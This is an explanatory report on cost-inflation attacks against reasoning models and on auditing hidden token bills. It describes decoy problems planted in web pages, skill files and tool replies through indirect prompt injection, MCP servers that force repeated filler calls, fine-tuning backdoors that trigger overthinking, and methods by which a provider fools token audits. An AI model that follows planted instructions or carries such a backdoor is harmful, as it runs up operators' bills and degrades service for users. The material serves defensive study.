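Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on a server that uses all eight of its GPUs to process one request at a time. They started with 100 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark as ordinary traffic and replaced up to 10% of them with ReasoningBomb prompts. When 10% of requests were malicious and responses were capped at 32,768 tokens, the malicious requests took up 64.3% of the computing time.

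If a fraction $f$ of requests is malicious and each costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker's share of the computing time is

$$s = \frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)}$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $s = 0.643$, $r$ is about 16, but the paper's abstract reports a six- to sevenfold increase over ordinary queries.

The two figures differ mostly because they use different ordinary queries as the baseline. For the lower figure, Liu and colleagues gave the SimpleQA and SimpleBench averages equal weight, which produces a baseline of about 2,700 tokens. The simulation used SimpleQA alone, with an average of 1,158 tokens, and 18,759 divided by 1,158 is 16.2. The close match to the simulation's figure may be partly luck, since the token counts are averages over ten models.

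It also means the attacker's share depends heavily on what honest users ask. The table applies the formula to other kinds of ordinary traffic, assuming cost is proportional to output tokens.

| Ordinary traffic | Tokens per ordinary request | Relative cost of a malicious request | Attacker's share with 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,158 | 16.2 | 64% |
| SimpleQA and SimpleBench, weighted equally | 2,713 | 6.9 | 43% |
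| SimpleBench | 4,267 | 4.4 | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,926 | 1.6 | 15% |

Prompts like these could raise costs by a far larger percentage for a chatbot that answers simple customer questions than for a service for mathematicians. If the chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day at $25 per million output tokens, ordinary traffic resembling SimpleQA would cost about $290 a day. Replacing 1,000 of those requests with ReasoningBomb prompts would raise that to about $730.

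The simulation's results for honest users don't quite fit the 64.3% figure. Without an attack, the server completed 8.52 ordinary requests a minute. If attackers took 64.3% of its time, that rate should fall to about 3.0, but the reported rate is 4.28, which implies that a malicious request takes only about nine times as much server time as an ordinary one. Random variation may explain some of the gap, since throughput without an attack was 8% higher with the 32,768-token cap than with half that cap, and a higher cap shouldn't speed anything up. That variation is too small to explain the whole gap, so a range of nine to 16 times is safer than either figure alone.

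Real servers also batch requests, so an attack would probably delay honest users less than it did in the simulation. The share of computing time is a better measure of an attack's cost than of the delay it causes.

A large provider would probably see far less than 10% malicious traffic. If one request in 1,000 were malicious and took 16 times as much computing time as a normal request, attackers would use 1.6% of the total. But for a small operator with 1,000 requests a day, 10% is only 100 prompts, which one person could send.

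### Do the results apply to newer models?

The newest models in these four studies date from late 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The average of 19,263 reasoning tokens comes from a single team and depends on which models they chose and how much reasoning they allowed. The evidence for the general weakness is much stronger, because four teams using different methods and mostly different models all found prompts that made reasoning much longer.

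Newer models could be less vulnerable if they solve the puzzles faster or recognise sooner that a problem has no answer. The difference between GPT-5 and the other commercial models suggests that training or a lower effort level can reduce the damage considerably. But an attacker can ask harder questions or train a puzzle-writing model against a newer open model.

In ordinary use, the reasoning length of a 2026 model still varies greatly with the problem. In Moon's test of Claude Fable 5, the most expensive answer cost about 20 times as much as the median one, although nobody had written the problems to prolong the model's reasoning. Where users can set the effort level, an attacker who wants to run up a provider's costs can also start by choosing the most expensive setting the plan allows.

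## Documents, tools and model weights that raise someone else's bill

An attacker who sends costly prompts usually has to do it from an account that the provider can limit or close. The attacker can avoid this by tampering with something other people's requests depend on, such as a web page, a tool or the model itself. When an innocent user then asks an ordinary question, the operator or provider pays for far more computation than the question needs.

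### Indirect prompt injection

Many applications add outside text to the user's question before the model answers. For example, a chatbot may fetch a web page, and a coding agent reads a project's files. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions planted in a document. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where a model will read them while working for someone else.

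Some web pages already contain instructions planted for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for known forms of the attack in an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors, according to the Google report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The malicious example in the quoted passage is meant to delete the user's files, so these findings aren't evidence that anyone plants instructions to raise costs.

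### Decoy problems in retrieved text

The OverThink attack by Kumar and colleagues hides a decoy problem in content that the application retrieves. It involves a user, an operator, a provider and a third party. The attacker must be able to edit the content and test the text on the target reasoning model or a similar one, but doesn't need to see the user's question or the model's weights.

The attack has to make the reasoning much longer while keeping the visible answer correct and not mentioning the decoy, because a strange answer might lead someone to inspect the source. The model can ignore a hard puzzle, so the attack also needs to give it a plausible reason to solve the puzzle. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb, which lacks such a reason, for comparison, OpenAI's o1 used about 1,100 reasoning tokens, compared with 920 normally. With OverThink, which provides one, it used 13,500.

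The best decoys are not the problems that people find hardest. The simple puzzle in the earlier comparison was a Sudoku, which took 21,080 reasoning tokens, against 8,923 for olympiad problems. A Markov decision process, a textbook planning problem that involves many small calculations, took 14,932.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a Sudoku takes more tokens than an olympiad problem because the model can check each step. When a digit conflicts with another, the model has to go back and try again, and every failed attempt adds tokens. In an olympiad problem it's often unclear whether an approach is working, so the model may backtrack less and answer sooner. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the gap varies by model. Two OpenAI models used more than three times as many tokens on Sudoku as on olympiad problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used only 1.4 times as many. Whether or not the explanation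 is right, an operator can't estimate how many tokens a passage will use from how difficult it looks.

### How much a decoy adds

The largest tests, by Kumar and colleagues, used planning problems as decoys, worded generally enough that an attacker could paste them into any page. The tests covered nine models and three collections of questions. FreshQA has factual questions with long Wikipedia pages, SQuAD has questions about short passages, and MuSR has puzzles based on stories, such as murder mysteries. Reasoning increased by up to 13 times on FreshQA, 46 times on SQuAD and 12 times on MuSR. The table shows the results for o1.

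| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | With a decoy | Increase | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91%, 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100%, 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 74%, 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 34%, 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 56%, 64% |

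The ratios differ widely, but the decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every row, or 16 to 18 cents at $25 per million tokens. The ratio of 46 is high mostly because a SQuAD question normally needs little reasoning.

Token use rose less in other models. Mistral's reasoning model used about three times as many tokens on FreshQA, and DeepSeek-R1 used at most twice as many on MuSR. Accuracy usually changed by a few percentage points, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on MuSR's murder mysteries, and Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. Each MuSR task had about 50 questions, so Claude's drop amounts to about seven answers.

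An attacker can make a model use more reasoning tokens by tailoring the decoy to a particular page. On 50 FreshQA questions, the strongest tailored version made GPT-5 use 15,500 reasoning tokens, almost 28 times the normal number. But the decoy also began to affect the answers, and a score for how well they kept to the user's question fell from 100% to 90% on GPT-5 and to 80% on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who tries to maximize token use is therefore more likely to be discovered.

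Text that an attacker develops on one model can work on another. Decoys developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys developed on the smaller o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold.

A lower effort level reduces the extra reasoning an attack causes but doesn't prevent it. Under attack, o1 used 10,180 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort. The low-effort figure is still six times what the model used at high effort without an attack.

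Decoys in images had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as artistic styles or captions in other languages, to pictures of everyday things and asked simple questions about them. In a test with 15 altered images, reasoning rose 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6.

### Coding agents

Coding agents read many files that their users didn't write. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in project descriptions, program code, and skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. For each type of file, they used 30 tasks, such as writing a blackjack game. Decoys in skill files increased reasoning the most, and the table gives the averages for that file type.

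| Agent | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Increase | Output tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186, 795 | 4.3 times | 2,657, 9,929 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225, 622 | 2.8 times | 2,495, 10,545 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722, 9,175 | 12.7 times | 182, 389 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but its introduction, results and conclusion all support 12.7 times. In one example, an OpenCode run went from 215 tokens to 9,693, a 45-fold increase.

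Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three agents, which is true of its reasoning tokens, but its output more than quadrupled. The agents often wrote extra program files to solve the decoy, and those tokens count as output rather than reasoning. Counting reasoning and output together, the decoy added roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tokens in every agent. An operator that watched only reasoning tokens would miss most of the increase in Codex and Claude Code. The finished programs passed all their tests, so users had no obvious reason to complain.

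### Defences and their effect on answers

Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrail products, and none flagged the decoys. They also tested two ways of cleaning retrieved text before the main model reads it. In filtering, another model keeps only the parts relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the whole text, which may break up the decoy. The results below are for MuSR.

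| Defence | Type of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 540 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering worked poorly against both types of decoy. With the general decoy, most of the extra reasoning remained and every answer was wrong, perhaps because the filter kept the decoy and dropped the evidence. With the tailored decoy, the extra reasoning disappeared but accuracy halved. (The paper's text gives 40% for this case, while its table gives 30%.) A tailored decoy ties the problem to facts that the answer depends on, so a filter that removes the problem may also remove those facts.

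Paraphrasing looks better. It removed most or all of the extra reasoning, and accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower than without an attack. But accuracy was 100% under attack with no defense and only 60% with no attack, which suggests a very small sample, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance.

Paraphrasing also adds to the operator's bill. FreshQA requests contain about 7,300 input tokens, mostly retrieved text, and rewriting that text would generate about as many tokens as the decoy adds. The operator would have to do this for every page, including the vast majority that are harmless. Paraphrasing makes sense only if a much cheaper model does it or the passages are short.

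Kumar and colleagues also propose setting the reasoning level based only on the user's question, before the model sees any retrieved text, so that a web page couldn't influence it. They didn't test this, and the results for o1 at low effort suggest that a decoy could still be expensive at whatever level the system chose.

### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Kumar and colleagues argue that models have become more vulnerable over time. Under attack, o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 (August 2025) used about 3,600. They describe this as a 1.3-fold increase, though the counts give about 1.65. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900, a 2.3-fold increase.

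For OpenAI's models, the trend depends on the questions. The counts match those for FreshQA. On SQuAD, the newer GPT-5 used 2,940 tokens under attack, compared with 4,900 for o3-mini. The older o1 used more than either on both sets. So it's hard to say that each generation is more vulnerable than the last, but there is no sign that the problem is going away.

Prices make a clearer difference. The price per million output tokens rose about 3.3-fold between the two Claude models, from $15 to $50. Kumar and colleagues report a rise of more than 16-fold, from $3 to $50, but $3 was Claude 3.7's input price. Even with the smaller increase, the cost of reasoning for one attacked question rose from about 2.6 cents to 19.5 cents.

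### Tools that keep asking for another call

Agents also read what their tools return. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use programs run by other companies. Whoever runs such a program, called an MCP server, controls both the tool's description and its replies. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, includes denial of wallet through chains of tool calls. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a malicious server uses a feature called sampling to have the user's model generate content for it, so the server's owner doesn't have to pay for a model.

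*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool server that prolongs an otherwise normal task. The attacker controls the tool's text but can't change the user's question, the model or the agent's software. Once the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate purpose, the server reports that the job is still in progress and requires another call containing a long block of filler. After several rounds, it returns the correct result.

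A limit on the length of each response doesn't prevent this, because it applies again at every step. If the limit is $M$ tokens and the agent makes $n$ calls, the calls can contain up to

$$nM$$

tokens in total. In these tests $M$ was 16,384 and the attack used six calls, so they could contain up to 98,304. Average output per request under attack ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens across six models and two sets of tasks.

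Mistral Large had the highest ratio, 658, using 57,255 tokens on tasks that normally took 87. ByteDance's Seed-32B had the lowest, about 66. It used more tokens under attack than Mistral Large (85,037), but it also normally used more (1,298). At $25 per million tokens, the attack added between $1.43 and $2.23 per request, about ten times what an OverThink decoy added on o1.

These figures cover output only. An agent normally resends the conversation with each new call, so the model also has to reread all the filler it has generated so far. If each call adds $M$ tokens, the rereading comes to

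$$M\,(1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1)) = \frac{M\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

If each call writes 10,000 tokens and rereads all earlier output, six calls produce 60,000 output tokens and reread 150,000 tokens as input. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, before any discount for cached text, the output costs $2.40 and the input $1.20. With 12 calls, the output costs $4.80 and the input $5.28. Doubling the number of calls nearly triples the bill, from $3.60 to $10.08, although no response is longer.

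The models usually still completed the task when attacked. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it prolonged the run and the final answer was still right, which happened in 76% to 96% of cases. Without an attack, the models completed 84% to 100% of the tasks. The attacks may have reduced accuracy by less than this gap suggests, since some failed attacks could have been short runs with correct answers.

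The attack also slowed other work on the same eight-GPU server to about half its normal speed. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 queries at once, and the prolonged runs filled 35% to 74% of the memory for cached results, compared with less than 1% normally. Feng and colleagues found only small delays, but just nine of their roughly 900 requests were very long.

Existing filters and monitors rarely flagged the attack, and limits on a whole session reduced its cost without preventing it.

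For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested OverThink on the same models. They put the decoy in the user's question because these tasks didn't involve retrieved documents. On one set of tasks, the increase in output ranged from 1.5 times on Llama-3.3-70B to 20 times on GLM-4.5-Air. GLM's success rate fell from 95% to 57.5%, so a decoy doesn't always leave the answer intact.

### The same idea in a working agent

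Zhou and colleagues used a simulator in which each task needed only one tool and the tools returned placeholder data. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar attack in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people extend by installing skills. Its malicious skill required several rounds of supposed verification before returning a harmless result.

Because the agent could run programs, the models often wrote a short script to produce the filler instead of generating it themselves. At the strongest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated only 1,273 output tokens. The cost still rose because the model reread its instructions, the list of installed skills and the history of the task at every step.

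| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens with the malicious skill | Cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | $0.02, $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | $0.008, $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | $0.19, $1.01 |

Claude ran out of room for the growing history, had to condense it, and never returned the expected result, so the operator would have paid a dollar for a failed task.

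The costs are upper limits because they leave out discounts for cached text, which made up about 90% of Gemini's input. The ratios are also approximate because the normal requests were comparable, but not identical, to the attacked ones.

Input rose between 3 and 16 times, far below 658. Part of the reason is that a working agent already rereads thousands of tokens for a simple request, so any added input is a smaller multiple of the total. The gap in money is narrower, since the skill added as much as 82 cents per request on Claude, compared with at least $1.43 for the simulated attack at $25 per million tokens. According to *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), a variant in which a customer supplies both the tool and the prompt raised the number of requests up to 94-fold.

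### Models trained to overthink

An attacker can also make a model reason excessively by giving it a backdoor, a behaviour it learns in training but shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who publishes an altered model for others to download. A developer builds a service on it, and the attacker later sends that service requests containing the trigger.

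Yi and colleagues trained five open models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a mixture of normal and triggered examples. The attacker could choose between a weaker and a stronger trigger. The weaker one made responses about two to four times as long as those from models trained only on normal examples, and the stronger one made them about three to five times as long. Twenty examples for each trigger, alongside 100 normal ones, were enough to create the backdoor in one of the models.

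Accuracy mostly improved when the trigger was present, and never fell by more than three points. On MATH-500, one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%. The training probably explains much of the gain. The normal examples had short worked solutions, and models trained on them averaged fewer than 300 tokens per problem, so the extra checking may have restored reasoning they needed. The longest average response with a trigger was about 900 tokens, which would cost just over two cents at $25 per million tokens.

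*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ReasoningBomb, produced much longer reasoning. The attacker controls only part of the data that someone else uses to fine-tune a model, perhaps by publishing a dataset or working at a company that offers fine-tuning. When the trigger is present, the model adds a long, fluent passage to its reasoning that does not help solve the problem. The table gives the results for the stronger of two settings. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that need much less reasoning than MATH-500.

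| Model | Increase, MATH-500 | Change in accuracy | Increase, GSM8K | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17.6 times | −37% | 62.6 times | −82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.9 times | −8% | 63.9 times | −5% |
| OpenR1-Qwen 7B | 10.7 times | −9% | 51.3 times | −27% |
| Light-R1 7B | 16.4 times | −23% | 57.4 times | −86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 17.1 times | 0% | 54.8 times | 0% |
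| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12.1 times | −8% | 59.6 times | 0% |

The attack preserves the final answers only for the larger models, despite the abstract's broader claim. Two of the smaller models lost more than 80% of their accuracy on GSM8K, which a victim would notice quickly. The ratios are much higher on the easier problems, probably because the added passage is about the same length whatever the question.

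A backdoor lengthens reasoning more reliably than a decoy. In a comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, the BadThink backdoor more than doubled reasoning length in 94% of runs, while OverThink's decoys did so in 20%.

### Downloading open weights

An operator that runs an open model pays for the hardware, so it bears the full cost of a backdoor. The risk depends mainly on where the model came from. The original developer's release is safer than a copy that a stranger has modified. Fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor if the operator uses a public dataset or hires someone else to do the work.

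Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the BadReasoner models' responses averaged within about 40 tokens of those from normally trained models, so tests of accuracy and token use on typical questions could produce normal results. The backdoor also survived further training on 100 normal examples. When Yi and colleagues told the models to answer as concisely as possible, the stronger trigger still more than doubled the length of their responses.

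Operators that do their own fine-tuning can inspect the data for signs of an attack. Both attacks rely on examples with unusually long reasoning, which made up at least 10% of the dataset in the BadThink tests. Sorting the examples by length would probably expose that many. It might miss a handful of moderately long examples among many thousands, but neither study shows that an attack would work with such a small share.

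The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model. A public chatbot accepts text from anyone, while a company's internal tool is much harder to reach. But if the internal tool reads web pages or incoming email, an attacker might plant the trigger there, and an employee's ordinary question would then set it off. Neither study tested this.

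## Providers that overcount or pad hidden reasoning

To raise an operator's bill, an outsider has to introduce something the operator doesn't notice, such as a decoy problem or a tampered model. A provider that charges by the token doesn't need to, because it already runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the invoice. The operator sees only the question, the answer and the token count. If the count is too high, the operator overpays and the provider keeps the difference.

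### Why buyers can't check the count

When a developer sends a request to a reasoning model, the reply contains the answer and a usage report. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a report from OpenAI's o4-mini that lists 2,950 output tokens, including 2,624 for reasoning. The developer can roughly count the other 326 tokens, but not the reasoning tokens, which are hidden. The hidden share is often higher. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token on four OpenAI models. At 25 to one, a provider that overstated the reasoning by 10% would raise the output charge by almost 10%.

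The main commercial reason researchers give for hiding the reasoning is that a competitor could train its own model on it. This worry is realistic, since DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is open and one public dataset built from it covers 220,000 mathematics problems, with two to four worked solutions for each. Sun and colleagues add that raw reasoning is full of false starts that might confuse users, and that hiding it lets a provider change its system without changing what customers see. Reasoning can also repeat private information or help people get around a model's safety training.

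OpenAI and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4 returned its full reasoning encrypted, so customers couldn't read it.

Even if a provider published all the reasoning, customers couldn't verify the token count from the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of "Damascus". A model might generate it as two tokens, but the provider could report four and the customer would see the same word.

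### Four ways to charge too much

A customer may pay too much because the provider reports a false count, adds useless text, uses more reasoning than the task needs, or charges for a better model than the one it used.

| Practice | What the provider computes | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| False count | Less than it bills for | Yes |
| Useless text | Cheap filler, or copies of earlier text | Yes, if it bills the filler as reasoning |
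| More reasoning than needed | Everything it bills for | Depends on the motive and on what it told the customer |
| Cheaper model than promised | The work, on a worse model | Yes, unless it's a mistake or the contract allows it |

Excess reasoning is the hardest to judge. A provider might set a high default effort level to get good answers and publish that default, as with the Claude models that now reason automatically. That's a product choice, even if it costs some customers a lot. But if a provider secretly instructs the model to think for as long as possible, Sun and colleagues count that as inflation. The bill looks the same in both cases because the model really did generate the tokens.

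Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five such secret interventions on visible answers from four open models. All five made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. When the simplest intervention, a hidden instruction, was used, another model still judged 97% of the answers natural. Their definition covers any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one meant to improve quality. This seems too broad for a test of dishonesty, since it would include an ordinary hidden instruction to explain answers clearly.

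A provider can also profit from excess reasoning without hiding anything. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that both charge 25% more than their costs. The first can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or reason for longer and reach 90% at a cost of $1. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

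| First provider's choice | Value to user | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| More reasoning | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

More reasoning quadruples the provider's profit and halves the user's gain. The user stays because the rival's best offer is worth only about 38 cents. In experiments with open models, Velasco and colleagues found that markets like this were up to 19% inefficient, by a standard measure that compares the total gain under competition with the best possible total gain.

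Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, ran 106 programming tasks and varied how many candidate answers the system generated before it picked one. As that number rose, the customer's bill always grew faster than the cost of running the model on the three services for which they had prices. *Strategic Self-Consistency*, which studies the same kind of repeated answering, points out that reasoning models are especially expensive to use this way because every extra attempt includes its own long reasoning.

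Substituting a cheaper model cuts the provider's costs without changing the token count. If a customer pays 50 cents for 20,000 tokens from a model priced at $25 per million, and the provider uses one priced at $5 per million, the customer gets 10 cents' worth of output. A provider might do this for every request or only for some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of resellers, notes that a misconfigured system can have the same effect, so finding the wrong model doesn't prove fraud.

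### CoIn: committing to the hidden tokens

Sun, Wang and their colleagues at the University of Maryland have proposed two audits for hidden reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) describes one in which the provider has to commit to its tokens before anyone questions the bill.

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses an embedding model, chosen by the auditor, to turn each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
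2. The provider converts each token's numbers into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code is left. It sends this final code, called the root, to the auditor. The provider can't add or swap a token later without changing the root.
3. If a customer doubts a bill, they pick a sample, by default 10% of the tokens in 30% of the blocks. The provider hands over the numbers for those tokens and the codes the auditor needs to recompute the root.
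4. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. If the scores are high enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the customer picks another block. If the blocks run out without a pass, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

A provider that bills for 30,000 tokens needs 30,000 entries behind the root, so it can't overcharge just by reporting a larger number. It would have to add filler entries, which the relevance scores are meant to catch.

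The better of two versions of CoIn caught padding 94.7% of the time on average when there were three filler tokens for every real one. The detection rate was only 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less reason to cheat by a small amount. That's true for one answer, but an operator with an honest reasoning bill of $1 million a year would still lose $100,000 a year to 10% padding.

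Honest providers can fail some of the checks too, because real reasoning contains digressions and dead ends. The two networks misjudged about 12% of genuine blocks and 17% of genuine token samples. Checking more blocks gives an honest provider more chances to pass but reveals more of its reasoning. A typical audit of an honest answer exposed the numbers for 38% of its blocks, from which a language model could recover the general meaning but not the wording. The paper's introduction reports the 94.7% detection rate together with exposure below 40%, but the exposure figure comes from a simpler version with a lower detection rate.

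CoIn works only if the provider agrees to take part and the customer trusts the auditor. It also assumes that the tokens used to compute the root are the ones the model generated while answering.

### PALACE: predicting a plausible count

The other audit, PALACE, comes from Wang and colleagues and requires the prompt, the answer and the reported number of reasoning tokens. A classifier sorts the request into mathematics, programming, medicine or general questions, and a small language model trained for that subject estimates how many reasoning tokens the answer took. The auditor flags the reported count if it is too far from the estimate. Many flags, or a large gap between the total reported and estimated counts, suggests inflation.

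The model learns by reinforcement learning. For a true count $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, its reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right)$$

so a guess of 8,000 tokens when the true count is 10,000 earns 0.8. The table shows the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total over all requests |
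|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

These estimates are too rough to justify challenging a single bill. With a 33% margin, the auditor would flag more than a third of honest mathematics bills. Totals are more useful. Their error for mathematics is 7%, so an auditor could detect a provider that overstated every count by 30%. The same overstatement would be harder to detect in medicine.

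The tests used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, whose reasoning tokens anyone can count. For a commercial model, PALACE needs the provider to release sample prompts, answers and reasoning as training data. Wang and colleagues require these samples to be genuine, so the audit depends on honest data from the company being audited.

### The provider supplies the evidence

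In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues acted as a dishonest provider and tried to pass both audits. They also tested a statistical audit from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), which is for services where the customer can read all the text but can't see how it divides into tokens. That audit estimates the token count of each text and keeps a running score of how far the provider's reports differ from the estimates. It flags the provider if the score passes a limit, which is designed to flag an honest provider at most 5% of the time.

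| Audit | What it checks | Highest average inflation without detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning is relevant | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Whether many reports are consistent overall | 51% |

The highest of eight inflation results against CoIn was 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 reasoning bill into one for $1,569. The lowest was 537%. Nearly all the reasoning in these tests was short, from two to seven blocks, or at most about 1,800 tokens. Shorter reasoning generally allowed larger percentage inflation, so the 1,469% figure may not apply to an answer with 20,000 reasoning tokens.

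The 247% for PALACE is how much the researchers could raise the audit's own estimate by tampering with the provider's training samples. When they could change only the wording of the answer, the estimate rose by at most 30% on average. Getting the samples from a source other than the provider would therefore remove most of the problem.

The method of evading the statistical audit looks easier to prevent. It relies on large overcounts in a minority of requests, which the running score misses. Judging by the published figures, the provider would bill an average text of about 1,900 tokens as nearly 12,000. English has roughly four characters per token, so the text would have only about 7,600 characters. A customer who compared the billed tokens with the character count for each request would notice.

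Hoque and colleagues trace all these failures to two shared weaknesses. First, each audit checks a substitute for the real count. Relevant text might not have come from the model's reasoning, a plausible length might be wrong, and individual bills can be false even when the totals are accurate. Second, the provider controls the evidence and can often run the audit privately before reporting anything. Better scoring reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring network after the provider had committed to its tokens, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%.

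### Has any provider been caught?

None of these studies shows a company that makes its own models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, overstating hidden reasoning. Hoque and colleagues showed only that a provider could do it under these audits. Still, the lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because customers can't see what they would need to check.

The documented irregularities involve resellers, often called gateways, that offer many companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten unnamed gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). For requests to GPT-5, their classifier labelled 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5, but only 13% from one gateway and 35% from another. This suggests that some gateways substitute other models.

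Two gateways also charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied. One bill was 7.6% higher than expected, and the other was 62.8% higher, at $11.09 instead of $6.81. The other eight gateways' bills matched their published prices. However, Lin and colleagues calculated the expected bills from the gateways' own token counts, so this comparison would miss a false count. One gateway with no billing gap reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's service did on the same test. Its answers may have been longer, or they may have come from a different model. GPT-4o doesn't have hidden reasoning, so these results don't measure the practice that CoIn and PALACE are meant to detect.

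Chen and colleagues looked for needlessly long visible answers at 15 resellers of OpenAI models. They sent each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. If the service has already lengthened its answers, the request should have less effect. In tests on open models, the average false alarm rate was below 2%, but it reached 7% for one model with a harmless system prompt.

The audit flagged seven of the 15 services, but Chen and colleagues say this doesn't prove deliberate manipulation. Six of the seven scored exactly the minimum for a flag. All seven were among the ten services that offered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the four that offered GPT-4o mini were flagged. This may be only because newer models respond less to a request for length, which is hard to rule out without results from OpenAI's own service.

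### Evidence the provider can't forge

Hoque and colleagues suggest that stronger evidence could come from trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or an independent party that runs the request again. They didn't build any of these.

Trusted hardware is a sealed part of a processor that runs approved code and signs a record of what it did, which the machine's owner can't alter. If the sealed part only counts tokens, it can prevent false counts for visible text, but a provider could still feed it padded reasoning and get a validly signed count. To prevent that, the hardware also has to certify the model run that generated the tokens. Sun and colleagues put the slowdown on modern hardware at under 3% in some cases. Customers would still have to trust the chip maker.

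*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a prototype for agents that buy model calls through a reseller. The customer signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models and limits on calls and spending. Both companies in a handover sign a record of it, and the provider issues a receipt for each call. An auditor then matches receipts to calls one by one. This catches a reseller that bills one genuine receipt twice and omits another, which checking each receipt separately could miss.

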